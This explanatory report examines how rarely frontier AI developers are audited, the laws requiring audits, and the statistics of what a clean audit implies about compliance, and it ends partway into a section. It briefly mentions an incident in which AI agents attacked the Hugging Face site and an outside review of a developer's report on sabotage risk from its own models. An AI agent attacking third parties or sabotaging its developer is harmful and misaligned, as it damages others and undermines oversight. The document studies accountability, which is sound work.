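# What audit results reveal about compliance when audits of AI developers are rare

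## Who audits AI developers and how often

In an audit of an AI developer, someone outside the company's management checks whether the company's claims are true and whether its conduct meets a stated rule. The developers discussed here build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of such a model comes from the company that built it, which writes a safety policy, tests the model and publishes a summary of the tests. Since 2025, lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois have made much of that reporting compulsory, and those in Illinois have also required an outsider to check the result every year from 2028.

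Other industries have long been audited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that company accounts, food supply chains and consumer products all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI systems do. They also cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals although both had auditors. So a company can get a clean audit despite a serious violation. How often that happens depends on how often auditors look and how much they see.

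### The basic terms

In one year, a fictional developer called Tarn produces twenty versions of its model, releases four of them to customers and runs 200 capability tests. These test what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as guide a beginner through making a pathogen or break into a company's network unaided. The law requires Tarn to report all 200 results. Tarn violates it by leaving out one test, in which the model did alarmingly well at planning a cyberattack.

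An outside firm's check of whether Tarn's report is true and complete is an audit, whoever pays for it. An audit is an inspection if a public authority conducts it under legal powers to demand documents or access. An audit that ends without a finding of violation is a pass, so Tarn passes if the auditor never comes across the missing test.

The audit probability, *q*, is the chance that someone audits Tarn in a given year. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that an audit, if one takes place, finds an existing violation. Coverage is the share of Tarn's relevant activities that the audit examines. For example, an auditor who pulls the records of ten tests out of 200 has a coverage of 5 percent.

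Coverage and the detection rate, *d*, are easy to confuse. Suppose the auditor picks the ten tests at random from a complete list and always notices when one is missing from the report. The chance of picking the missing one is 10 in 200, so *d* is 0.05, the same as the coverage. An auditor who overlooks half of what the records show has the same coverage but a *d* of 0.025. If Tarn draws up the list itself and leaves the embarrassing test off it, *d* falls to zero for this method, however many records the auditor checks.

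The chance that an auditor catches Tarn in a given year is *q* × *d*. With an even chance of an audit and a *d* of 0.05, that is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percent. Making the audit certain raises the chance to 5 percent, and raising it further requires the auditor to examine more or examine it better. Audits can therefore be rare in two senses. Each developer may have few audits per year (low *q*), or each audit may cover only a few of a developer's many training runs, tests and releases (low coverage). The laws passed so far mostly address how often audits happen.

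### Rules that require audits

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on July 6, 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. From then on, *q* is 1 for every developer the law covers.

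The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill that became law, shows what the auditor is meant to check. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new or substantially modified model it deploys, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under that framework, along with their results. This duty is close to Tarn's, but it does not clearly cover tests that a company runs outside its framework. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations.

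The text sets no minimum number of tests or models that the auditor must examine. But it requires the audit report to describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, so readers may be able to estimate the coverage. The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish it with redactions.

California and New York require AI developers to make disclosures, but neither state's statute requires independent audits of their compliance, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists its requirements for large developers. They must publish a framework, report the results of safety assessments when they release a model, and send the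 state a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has much the same requirements. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, or to appoint independent experts to do it, when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. Article 92 sets no frequency for evaluations, so the office determines *q*. Signatories to the voluntary Code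 of Practice that accompanies the Act also commit to using independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

### Rules that invite audits, and proposals to require them

On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's guide to the laws. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from January 1, 2029, only those on it may sell or conduct audits of an AI system's compliance with California law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organization", for auditors who can show the state that they have the expertise to assess AI risks. Developers have a modest incentive to use these auditors, because a court hearing a claim over harm from a model may treat the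 fact of an audit as relevant but not conclusive.

Nine days later Newsom brought the timetable forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations and until December 1, 2027 to complete the groundwork for the auditor register. He also asked the agency to work with national experts and recommend by November 16, 2026 whether to go further. The options he listed included outside verification of the reports developers already have to file and auditors stationed inside the companies.

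The agency's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the California Governor's November 18 statement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verification organizations would test continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, UA.News reported in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would address both senses of rarity, because an auditor present throughout training sees runs and tests that never lead to a release. However, the proposal is only a recommendation, and without legislation California developers remain free to go unaudited. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, according to CalMatters in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt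 dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Federal efforts to have AI developers audited consist of a voluntary accord and a bill. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. The National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The accord also imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors the accord's flexibility, says the Federal Trade Commission might pursue a company for breaking a public promise. That would cover a signatory that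 hired no auditor, but it is harder to see how it would cover one whose auditor examined very little.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require an independent organization to judge whether a large developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough. CBS News reported in September, in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, that OpenAI supported the audit provision without endorsing the whole bill. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the bill was still before Congress in October, and a Democratic co-chair of the House AI caucus had called for a committee vote. Its passage could also matter in Illinois, where the engrossed state bill would let a developer comply through a federal rule instead if that rule requires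 audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

### The audits so far

Outsiders have tested AI models for years, but most of that work falls short of an audit as defined above. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary paying customer, sending the model questions and reading its answers. They mostly tested what models can do, and seldom examined how the company makes decisions or whether its safeguards work as described. A capability test can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether Tarn reported all of its own tests, because the evaluator never sees Tarn's records.

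Few outside reviews of AI developers have had access to non-public information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count this review "among the first AAL-1 audits", where AAL-1 is the lowest level of assurance they define. They also mention an outside review of the safety work behind gpt-oss, a model whose trained parameters OpenAI released to the public, and assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic made of each other's systems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, sometimes with access to internal documents or the model's written-out reasoning. Developers took part voluntarily, so these tests were not inspections.

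The best-known case of 2026 was METR's investigation of an accident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation cost about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The model came from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack. Because the investigation examined an event that was already widely known, it is a poor guide to what METR would have found in a routine audit with no known incident.

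The exact number of audits can't be determined. Outside evaluators usually work under confidential contracts whose terms neither regulators nor the public can see, and developers sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them, as Brundage and colleagues found in a January 2026 paper. They also concluded that full frontier AI auditing, with deep access and against proper standards, did not yet exist. Some audits may never have been announced, but only a handful are on record across the whole industry. The probability *q* that a randomly chosen developer is audited in a randomly chosen year has therefore been well below 1.

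### How much of a developer one audit examines

Annual audits would settle *q* but would not increase coverage, because each developer has many models to examine. Brundage and colleagues list what a typical company has at any moment: successive checkpoints saved during training, variants of the same model with different post-training, research models used only internally, previews for partners, versions adjusted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find the flagship model well controlled while the company runs a riskier one internally, a problem they call portfolio blindness. If Tarn has twenty versions and its auditor examines one, even a perfectly accurate verdict covers only a twentieth of them.

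The systems that an auditor examines can also change after the audit. Staff can alter a system's behaviour without training a new model, by changing the background instructions the company gives it, the filters around it, the tools it can use or the thresholds at which monitoring raises an alarm. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a finding can therefore go out of date within days or weeks, and they observe that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders a fresh look. Even for the model that the auditor picked, a single yearly visit covers only a small share of the days in operation.

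Narrow audits can be defended on the grounds that some activities are more dangerous than others. An auditor who focuses on the most capable model may examine a twentieth of the versions but cover most of the risk. This is often sensible for public products. It is harder to defend when the company, which knows where its problems are, helps decide what the auditor sees. It is harder still for models used internally, because these can be the company's most capable and outsiders may not know they exist.

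### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of Tarn could both find no problems and still deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels differ in how long the auditor stays, how much the auditor sees, and how much the auditor must accept from the company without checking. The fourth column below is an inference from the access and methods they describe for each level.

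| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What stays on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | How the company trained the model; whether it has shown every relevant model, test and document | Achievable, with early pilots done |
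| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Whether the samples represent the rest; whether the records are genuine | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; authority to examine any area of concern | That nobody has built a deception designed to survive this scrutiny | Not yet feasible |
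| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, computing hardware and governance; checks designed to catch active deception | Very little | Not yet feasible |

Tarn's missing test shows how the levels differ. At AAL-1, the auditor runs their own tests and reads the papers Tarn hands over. If their tests happen to probe the same skill, they may discover that the model is good at planning cyberattacks, but they would have no way of knowing that Tarn had already found this and withheld it. At AAL-2, they see samples of the testing logs and records of Tarn's computer use, and they repeat some of Tarn's tests to check the published results. The missing test might turn up in a sample, or as computing time that the report doesn't account for. The auditor could still miss it, because samples leave things out and Tarn supplies the records. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits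 at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud.

AAL-3 removes most of the dependence on samples. The auditor can go anywhere, and cryptographic proof of origin makes it hard to alter a log afterwards without leaving a trace. A determined company could still keep the activity out of the logs altogether, for example by running the test on machines the auditor doesn't know about. Preventing this requires a full account of the computing hardware, so that no machine can do unexplained work. This is why only AAL-4 comes with the claim that the auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter. Below that level, the auditor relies on the company for some of the information needed to detect omissions.

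Nobody has carried out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues say that both need technical research first. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier developers generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The engrossed Illinois bill doesn't specify a level but requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards are still being written for AI, so the audits of 2028 could range from a few weeks with the company's documents to months with its logs.

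## What a pass says about one developer and about the industry

After the first audits required in Illinois, the public will mainly learn whether each developer passed. How reassuring a pass is depends on how likely the developer was to be in violation beforehand (*v*) and how likely the audit was to catch a violation (*d*).

### One developer after one audit

Suppose 30 of 100 developers like Tarn are breaking the reporting rule, so *v* is 0.30. Auditors examine all 100 and never accuse a compliant developer. With a *d* of 0.4, they catch 12 of the 30 violators and miss the other 18. Those 18 pass along with the 70 compliant developers, for a total of 88 passes. A developer that passed therefore has an 18 in 88 chance, or about 20 percent, of being in violation.

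The same reasoning works for any *v* and *d*:

probability of violation after a pass = *v*(1 − *d*) / [*v*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *v*]

The numerator is the share of developers that break the rule and slip through. The denominator is the share that pass, deservedly or not.

If the audit catches 90 percent of violations, a pass lowers the probability to 4 percent. But if the auditor sees only 5 percent of a developer's activities and catches 80 percent of the violations among them, *d* for a single hidden test is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04. If Tarn has hidden one test, the probability after a pass is then 29 percent, one percentage point lower than before the audit.

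The narrow audit is more likely to catch a developer that breaks the rule often. If Tarn had hidden ten of its 200 tests, an auditor who pulled ten records at random and noticed 80 percent of the omissions among them would have about a 34 percent chance of catching at least one. After a pass, the probability that Tarn had hidden tests would be 22 percent. So a pass is better evidence against a habit of hiding tests than against one well-chosen omission, although a single omitted test may matter most.

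Nobody has measured *v* for AI developers, so the 0.30 is only an illustration. With a *d* of 0.4, a pass should move someone who starts at 5 percent to 3 percent, and someone who starts at 60 percent to 47 percent. The two can agree on how strong the evidence is even though they will still disagree about Tarn.

### False alarms and the strength of the evidence

Auditors also make mistakes in the other direction. They may misread a log, or test a compliant model on an unlucky sample of questions. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, point out that a model judged non-compliant on one sample may well pass on another. Call the chance that an audit of a compliant developer ends in a finding the false-alarm rate, *f*. Compliant developers now pass with probability 1 − *f*, so the formula becomes:

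probability of violation after a pass = *v*(1 − *d*) / [*v*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*)]

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out the same calculation, which epidemiologists use to decide how far to trust a negative medical test. With *v* at 0.30 and *d* at 0.4, raising *f* from zero to 0.1 increases the chance that a developer that passed is in violation from 20 percent to 22 percent. False alarms make a pass slightly less reassuring because they cause some compliant developers to fail, which leaves compliant developers with a smaller share of the passes.

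The strength of the evidence is easier to see in odds. A *v* of 0.30 means the odds that the developer is in violation are 30 to 70. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which is the rate at which violators pass divided by the rate at which compliant developers pass. In the example, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, so the odds fall to 20 to 70. A pass is strong evidence of compliance when the ratio is near 0 and no evidence when it is 1. For the narrow audit with a *d* of 0.04 and no false alarms, the ratio is 0.96.

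If *f* is larger than *d*, the ratio rises above 1 and a pass counts slightly against the developer. This could happen if auditors penalized untidy paperwork and violators kept tidier files than compliant developers.

For a finding, the corresponding ratio is *d*/*f*. With the same numbers, it is 4, and a developer with a finding against it has a 63 percent chance of being in violation. A finding from even a fairly weak audit can be worth taking seriously if false alarms are rare.

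Several passes in a row are stronger evidence than one if each audit is a fresh attempt to find the same violation. With a *d* of 0.4 and no false alarms, five passes lower the probability of a violation from 30 percent to 3 percent, but with a *d* of 0.04 they lower it only to 26 percent. If every auditor works from Tarn's own incomplete list, even fifty passes leave it at 30 percent.

### Rare audits and clean records

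A pass is equally good evidence that a developer is compliant whether audits are rare or common, at least if the regulator picks developers at random and developers behave the same however often audits happen. Suppose there are 1,000 developers, 300 of them in violation, and the regulator audits 100 at random. On average, 30 of those are violators, of which 18 pass when *d* is 0.4, and 70 are compliant. The chance that a developer with a pass is in violation is 18 in 88, as before. Auditing all 1,000 would give 180 in 880, which is the same proportion, because the audit probability, *q*, multiplies both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

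Selection by lot matters here. If the regulator audits Tarn because of a tip from an employee, Tarn's *v* was higher before the audit. If it was 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, a pass leaves a 37.5 percent probability that Tarn is in violation. Tarn is then still more suspect than a developer nobody has looked at.

Rare audits limit what the regulator knows about the developers it did not audit. Each of those 900 developers still has a 30 percent chance of breaking the rule. Results also go out of date when audits are rare. Suppose a compliant developer has a 10 percent chance each year of starting to break the rule, and violators don't reform. For a developer that passed an excellent audit, with a *d* of 0.9, the chance that it is breaking the rule starts at 4 percent, then rises to 14 percent after one year, 22 after two, and back to 30 after three. Developers who expect no audit may also take more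 risks, which would raise *v*.

A pass also differs from having no recorded violation, which is true of any unaudited developer. In the example with 1,000 developers, auditors catch 12 of the 300 violators. That leaves 988 developers with clean records, of which 288, or 29 percent, are in violation. The result is the same as for the developer that passed the very narrow audit because the overall chance of a violator being caught, *q* × *d*, was also 4 percent here. Better audits would barely lower this figure. If *d* were 0.9 and the regulator still audited one developer in ten, a developer with a clean record would have a 28 percent chance of being in violation.

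The veterinary study *Use of a voluntary testing program to study the spatial epidemiology of Johne's disease* classed a Minnesota dairy herd as negative only if the farmer had tested enough cows. It calculated the number needed for each herd by assuming that 10 percent of cows in an infected herd are infected and that the test catches 52 percent of infected cows. It excluded herds with too few tests and no positives. A public register of AI audits could likewise list developers with too little audit coverage as "not established" instead of "passed".

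Like clean records, enforcement totals can reflect how much auditing was done rather than how well people complied. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, collected $6.5 billion from audits in fiscal 2025, down from $10 billion the year before, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The agency had lost thousands of enforcement workers and opened 26 percent fewer audits of people with incomes above $400,000, so the drop doesn't show that Americans became more honest. Some of it may also reverse as slow cases close.

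### A ceiling on the industry's violation rate

Every calculation so far has depended on the violation rate *v*, which audits can help estimate. Suppose a regulator audits *n* randomly chosen developers from a large industry and finds no violations. The violation rate might be zero, but there could easily be a few violators that weren't selected or that the auditor failed to catch.

Each audit ends in a finding with probability *v* × *d*, assuming no false alarms, so the chance that all *n* come back clean is (1 − *vd*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high *v* could be before this chance falls below 5 percent. Setting (1 − *vd*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *v* gives the 95 percent upper bound:

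highest violation rate not excluded = (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)) / *d*

Ten clean audits by perfect auditors give an upper bound of 26 percent on the share of developers in violation. If the auditors catch half of the violations, the bound doubles to 52 percent, so the result is compatible with violations at half of developers.

| Clean random audits | Bound if *d* = 1 | Bound if *d* = 0.5 | Bound if *d* = 0.2 |
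|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% | none |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | none |
| 30 | 10% | 19% | 48% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 24% |

"None" means that even if every developer broke the rule, that many clean audits would occur more than 5 percent of the time. If audits detect every violation, the upper bound after *n* clean audits is about 3/*n*, which gives 10 percent for 30 audits. For imperfect audits, one can divide this bound by *d* as before. The statistician Hanley proposed this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

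A bound of 26 percent does not mean that an estimated 26 percent of developers are in violation, or that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being lower. That probability would depend on what one believed before the audits. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire when someone later bases a decision on them. They prefer to state prior knowledge openly and update it.

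Suppose a regulator believes, from experience in similar industries, that about 30 percent of developers are in violation, and gives this belief the same weight as three violations seen in ten audits. If ten more audits, each certain to catch any violation, find none, the estimate falls to three in 20, or 15 percent. For a regulator that starts with no information, two standard ways of expressing ignorance mathematically give 8 percent and 5 percent on the same evidence. Winkler and colleagues count such conflicts as a reason to use real information where there is some. But the choice of starting belief is open to dispute, and a regulator that wants to announce good news could choose one that gives a low estimate. Publishing the bound beside the estimate would let readers see how much of the good news comes from the audits.

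The bound also assumes that the audits are independent. Ten audits spread across ten developers are more informative than ten spread across two, because one careless safety team may mishandle all of its company's models. Veterinary researchers have the same problem when they sample several cows from one herd. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a correction called the design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of animals sampled per herd and ρ measures how alike they are. With five models from each of two developers and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The ten audits are then equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 26 percent to roughly 59 percent.

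### An industry of twelve developers

The frontier AI industry is small, so the formula for a large industry overstates the uncertainty about compliance that remains after audits. A regulator that audits five of twelve developers, for example, learns about nearly half of the industry directly.

Suppose four of the twelve are in violation and the regulator draws five by lot. The first developer drawn is compliant with probability 8/12, the second with probability 7/11 if the first was, and so on. The chance of drawing only compliant developers is

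8/12 × 7/11 × 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 0.07

If four of the twelve developers are violators, five randomly chosen audits would all come back clean about 7 percent of the time, even if the auditors are perfect. That is above 5 percent, so five clean audits can't exclude four violators at the 95 percent level. They can exclude five violators, for which the chance is just under 3 percent. A sixth clean audit would exclude four as well. To exclude a single violator, the regulator would have to audit all twelve.

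*Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives the general version of this calculation and extends it to imperfect tests. If an audit has a 50% chance of catching a violation (*d* = 0.5), the five clean audits can't rule out even ten violators among the twelve developers.

Illinois will require an annual audit of every developer its law covers, so chance won't determine which of them are audited. If the law covered twelve developers, four of them in violation, and audits had a *d* of 0.5, there would still be a 6 percent chance that all four passed. With a *d* of 0.04, the regulator couldn't rule out that all twelve were in violation even if all twelve passed. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* states that certainty that an animal population is free of infection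 requires a perfect test of every individual. Compulsory annual audits would test every developer covered, but the test would be imperfect.

### Correcting the count when audits find something

Once audits produce findings, the obvious estimate of *v* is the share of audits that end in one. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) calls this kind of figure "a bad estimate" and supplies a correction. The share of audits with a finding, *p*, mixes violators caught with compliant developers wrongly accused:

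*p* = *dv* + *f*(1 − *v*)

Solving for *v* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

*v* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a regulator draws 40 model releases at random from the industry, and auditors report violations in six, or 15 percent. If the auditors catch half of the releases in violation and wrongly flag 5 percent of compliant ones, the estimated share of releases in violation is (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 22 percent. With the same detection rate but no false alarms, the estimate is 30 percent. If they wrongly flag 15 percent of compliant releases, the estimate is zero, because false alarms alone would explain all six findings.

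In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct the results of a rapid HIV test for the test's errors. Of 225 pregnant women tested in an East African study, 12 were positive, or 5.3 percent. An earlier validation study suggested that the test detected 94.1 percent of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of uninfected women. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated share of infected women to 2.4 percent. The test was good, but so many of the women were uninfected that a small false-positive rate accounted for more than half of the positive results. Similarly, in an industry where most developers comply, false alarms could account for more than half of the violations that audits report.

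The correction makes the estimate less certain. In the HIV example, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the result, was 3.7 percentage points, which was larger than the estimate. For the 40 releases, the 95 percent range runs from zero to about 47 percent even if *d* and *f* are known exactly. The estimator is undefined when *d* equals *f*, and it gives impossible answers when the inputs don't fit the data. For example, if none of the 40 audits had produced a finding, an *f* of 0.05 would imply a negative violation rate, and the regulator would do better to use the upper bound.

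Edwards and colleagues suspect that the biggest obstacle to using the method is the lack of good information on how often tests err. Medical researchers can compare a quick test with a better one, but AI auditors have no established equivalent. For now, a regulator can only try a range of plausible values of *d* and *f* and report how much the result changes.

### How the choice of audits distorts the estimate

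All the bounds and corrections above assume that the regulator chose its targets at random, but regulators usually have good reasons not to. An auditor with a small budget will choose developers that seem likely to break the rule, and may find violations in 80 percent of audits when only 30 percent of developers in the industry break it. An auditor who checks only flagship products, on which companies take the most care, may underestimate how common violations are.

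A regulator that knows each activity's odds of selection can correct some of the bias from auditing risky activities more often. Suppose the industry has 20 activities that look risky and 100 that look safe, and a regulator audits ten chosen at random from each group. It finds five violations among the risky ones and one among the safe ones. The raw rate is 6 in 20, or 30 percent. But each risky activity had a one in two chance of selection and each safe one had a one in ten chance, so each risky violation represents two and the safe one represents ten. That makes an estimated 20 violations among 120 activities, or 17 percent. This correction fails if some activities had no chance of selection, because weighting the audited activities can't account for them.

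Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested this trade-off on IRS audits of returns from 2006 to 2014 by comparing several ways of choosing whom to audit. When a model always picked the returns where it predicted the largest underpayment, the resulting estimate of underpayment across all taxpayers was substantially biased. Adding even a small share of random picks greatly reduced the bias but wasn't guaranteed to eliminate it. They also built a method that favours risky returns, gives the others a known chance of selection, and weights the results much as in the example above. This method removed the bias and found nearly as much unpaid tax as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more from sample to sample.

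Announcing an audit's date distorts the results in a different way. If Tarn knows that the auditor arrives on the first of March, it can switch its monitoring system on in February and off again in April. The audit result is then correct for March but doesn't apply to the rest of the year. Some violations leave traces that Tarn can't remove so quickly. A test missing from a published report is still missing in March, although Tarn has had time to go through the records that would reveal the omission. The bias is therefore worst for duties that a company can perform briefly and then drop.

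Voluntary publication distorts the estimated violation rate. Suppose auditors examine ten developers and find violations at three. If all seven clean developers publish their results but only one of the three violators does, the public sees one violation in eight audits, or 12.5 percent, instead of the 30 percent the auditors found. A developer could also commission several audits and publish only the best result. With a *d* of 0.4, a violator that hires three independent auditors has a 94 percent chance that at least one finds nothing. If every developer did this, one with a published pass would have a 29 percent chance of being in violation, instead of 20 percent.

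Statisticians can correct for missing results when they know how the missing cases differ. In the HIV study, 19 of the 244 pregnant women refused the test, and they were on average younger and better educated than those who took it. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled the refusers, which moved the estimate only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. This method works if refusal depends on traits the researchers recorded, such as age. But a company has already read its audit result when it decides whether to publish, and a correction based on the company's size or age won't account for that. A public list of every audit begun would help more, because readers could then see which developers had started an audit without publishing the result.

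### What the IRS learns from random audits

The IRS runs two kinds of audit. Most of its audits target returns likely to contain errors, in order to collect unpaid tax. The IRS audited only 1 percent of individual returns in 2010 and 0.5 percent in 2016, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). A separate National Research Program audits a random sample to measure how well taxpayers comply. It groups returns by features such as reported income, draws at random within each group, and weights the results to represent all filers. Henderson and colleagues describe these audits as close to line by line, whereas the targeted ones focus on particular issues. The IRS doesn't use the targeted audits to estimate how much income individuals fail to report.

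The random audits help the IRS estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. For 2014 to 2016 the IRS estimated the gap at $496 billion a year, so taxpayers voluntarily paid about 85 percent of their taxes on time. These figures come from *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

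Targeted audits could not have produced that percentage, because they provide little information about people the IRS had no reason to suspect. GAO's analysis of the random audits for 2014 and 2015 found that about 65 percent of sole proprietors (people who run a business in their own name) underreported their business income, by an average of $13,500. Another 28 percent reported it correctly, and 7.5 percent reported too much, a group that auditors looking for unpaid tax would have little reason to examine. The IRS also estimates that taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of income when employers or others report it to the agency too, and about 55 percent when there is little or no such reporting. A regulator of AI developers could use random audits to look for a similar pattern, for instance by checking whether companies misreport tests known only to them more often than tests that an outside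 evaluator also has on record.

Even careful random audits miss things. IRS examiners differ in how much unreported income they find, so the agency compares their results and estimates what the best examiner would have found in every case. This adjustment serves the same purpose as dividing by *d* in the formulas above. The adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the total is money that no examiner found in the sampled returns.

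This adjustment could be wrong in either direction. If all examiners overlook the same trick, the hypothetical best examiner does too. If some examiners see violations that aren't there, the adjustment can spread their mistakes to everyone else's cases. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the program's usual examiners did, which suggests that the first kind of error occurs. GAO recommended in 2024 that the IRS investigate why its audits miss so much. In its summary of the tax gap issue, GAO notes that the IRS has not taken steps to understand the specific causes.

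Random audits also reveal little about intent. The IRS lacks the data to separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes, and GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) could only estimate that annual losses from fraud are between $116 billion and $304 billion. A random audit of AI developers might likewise establish that 10 percent of tests are missing from reports without showing how many the developers meant to hide.

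The program has shrunk because it costs money and, critics complain, burdens people who have done nothing wrong. It sampled about 45,000 returns for 2001, its first year, and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015. Since then the sample has usually been about 4,000. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples will make the estimates less certain, especially for particular kinds of income.

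An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to sample, but it could sample their activities instead. If twelve developers each ran 200 capability tests a year, the regulator could draw from 2,400 tests. By Stevenson's formula, it would need a random sample of 444 to measure a violation rate of about 15 percent to within three percentage points, assuming perfect auditors and independent tests. The design effect would raise that number, since tests from the same developer resemble one another. The regulator would also need a complete list of the tests, because its sample would miss any test that Tarn never listed, just as the IRS's sample misses taxpayers who file no return.

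The IRS estimates can be years out of date. Before the 2001 sample, the last detailed study dated from the late 1980s, according to GAO's *Tax Administration*. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 came out in October 2022, six years after the period ended. For later years, the IRS publishes projections, which generally assume that people comply at the same rate as before. An IRS press release (2024) gave a projected gap of $696 billion for 2022 and described voluntary compliance as "remaining steady at 85%". But the individual audits behind that projection covered returns from 2014 to 2016, so they could not have revealed a later change in behaviour.

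In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Barry Johnson writes that a further update, due in autumn 2025, is late. Johnson, who set up an IRS research program on detecting underreported tax, argues that the delay will make it harder to judge how recent staff cuts and changes in tax law have affected compliance. AI regulators have less time, since findings about a frontier model can go out of date within weeks. They would need to draw small random samples continuously and publish the results while the models are still in use.

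## How often audits miss violations

The formulas for interpreting a pass all use a detection rate, *d*, which nobody has measured for audits of AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from other fields, where a second reviewer has sometimes checked the same material as the first. If the second reviewer finds every violation and reports no false ones, *d* is the first reviewer's count of violations divided by the second's. In practice, second reviewers also miss violations, which makes this ratio too high, and sometimes report violations that aren't there, which makes it too low.

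### Thirty-two companies reviewed twice

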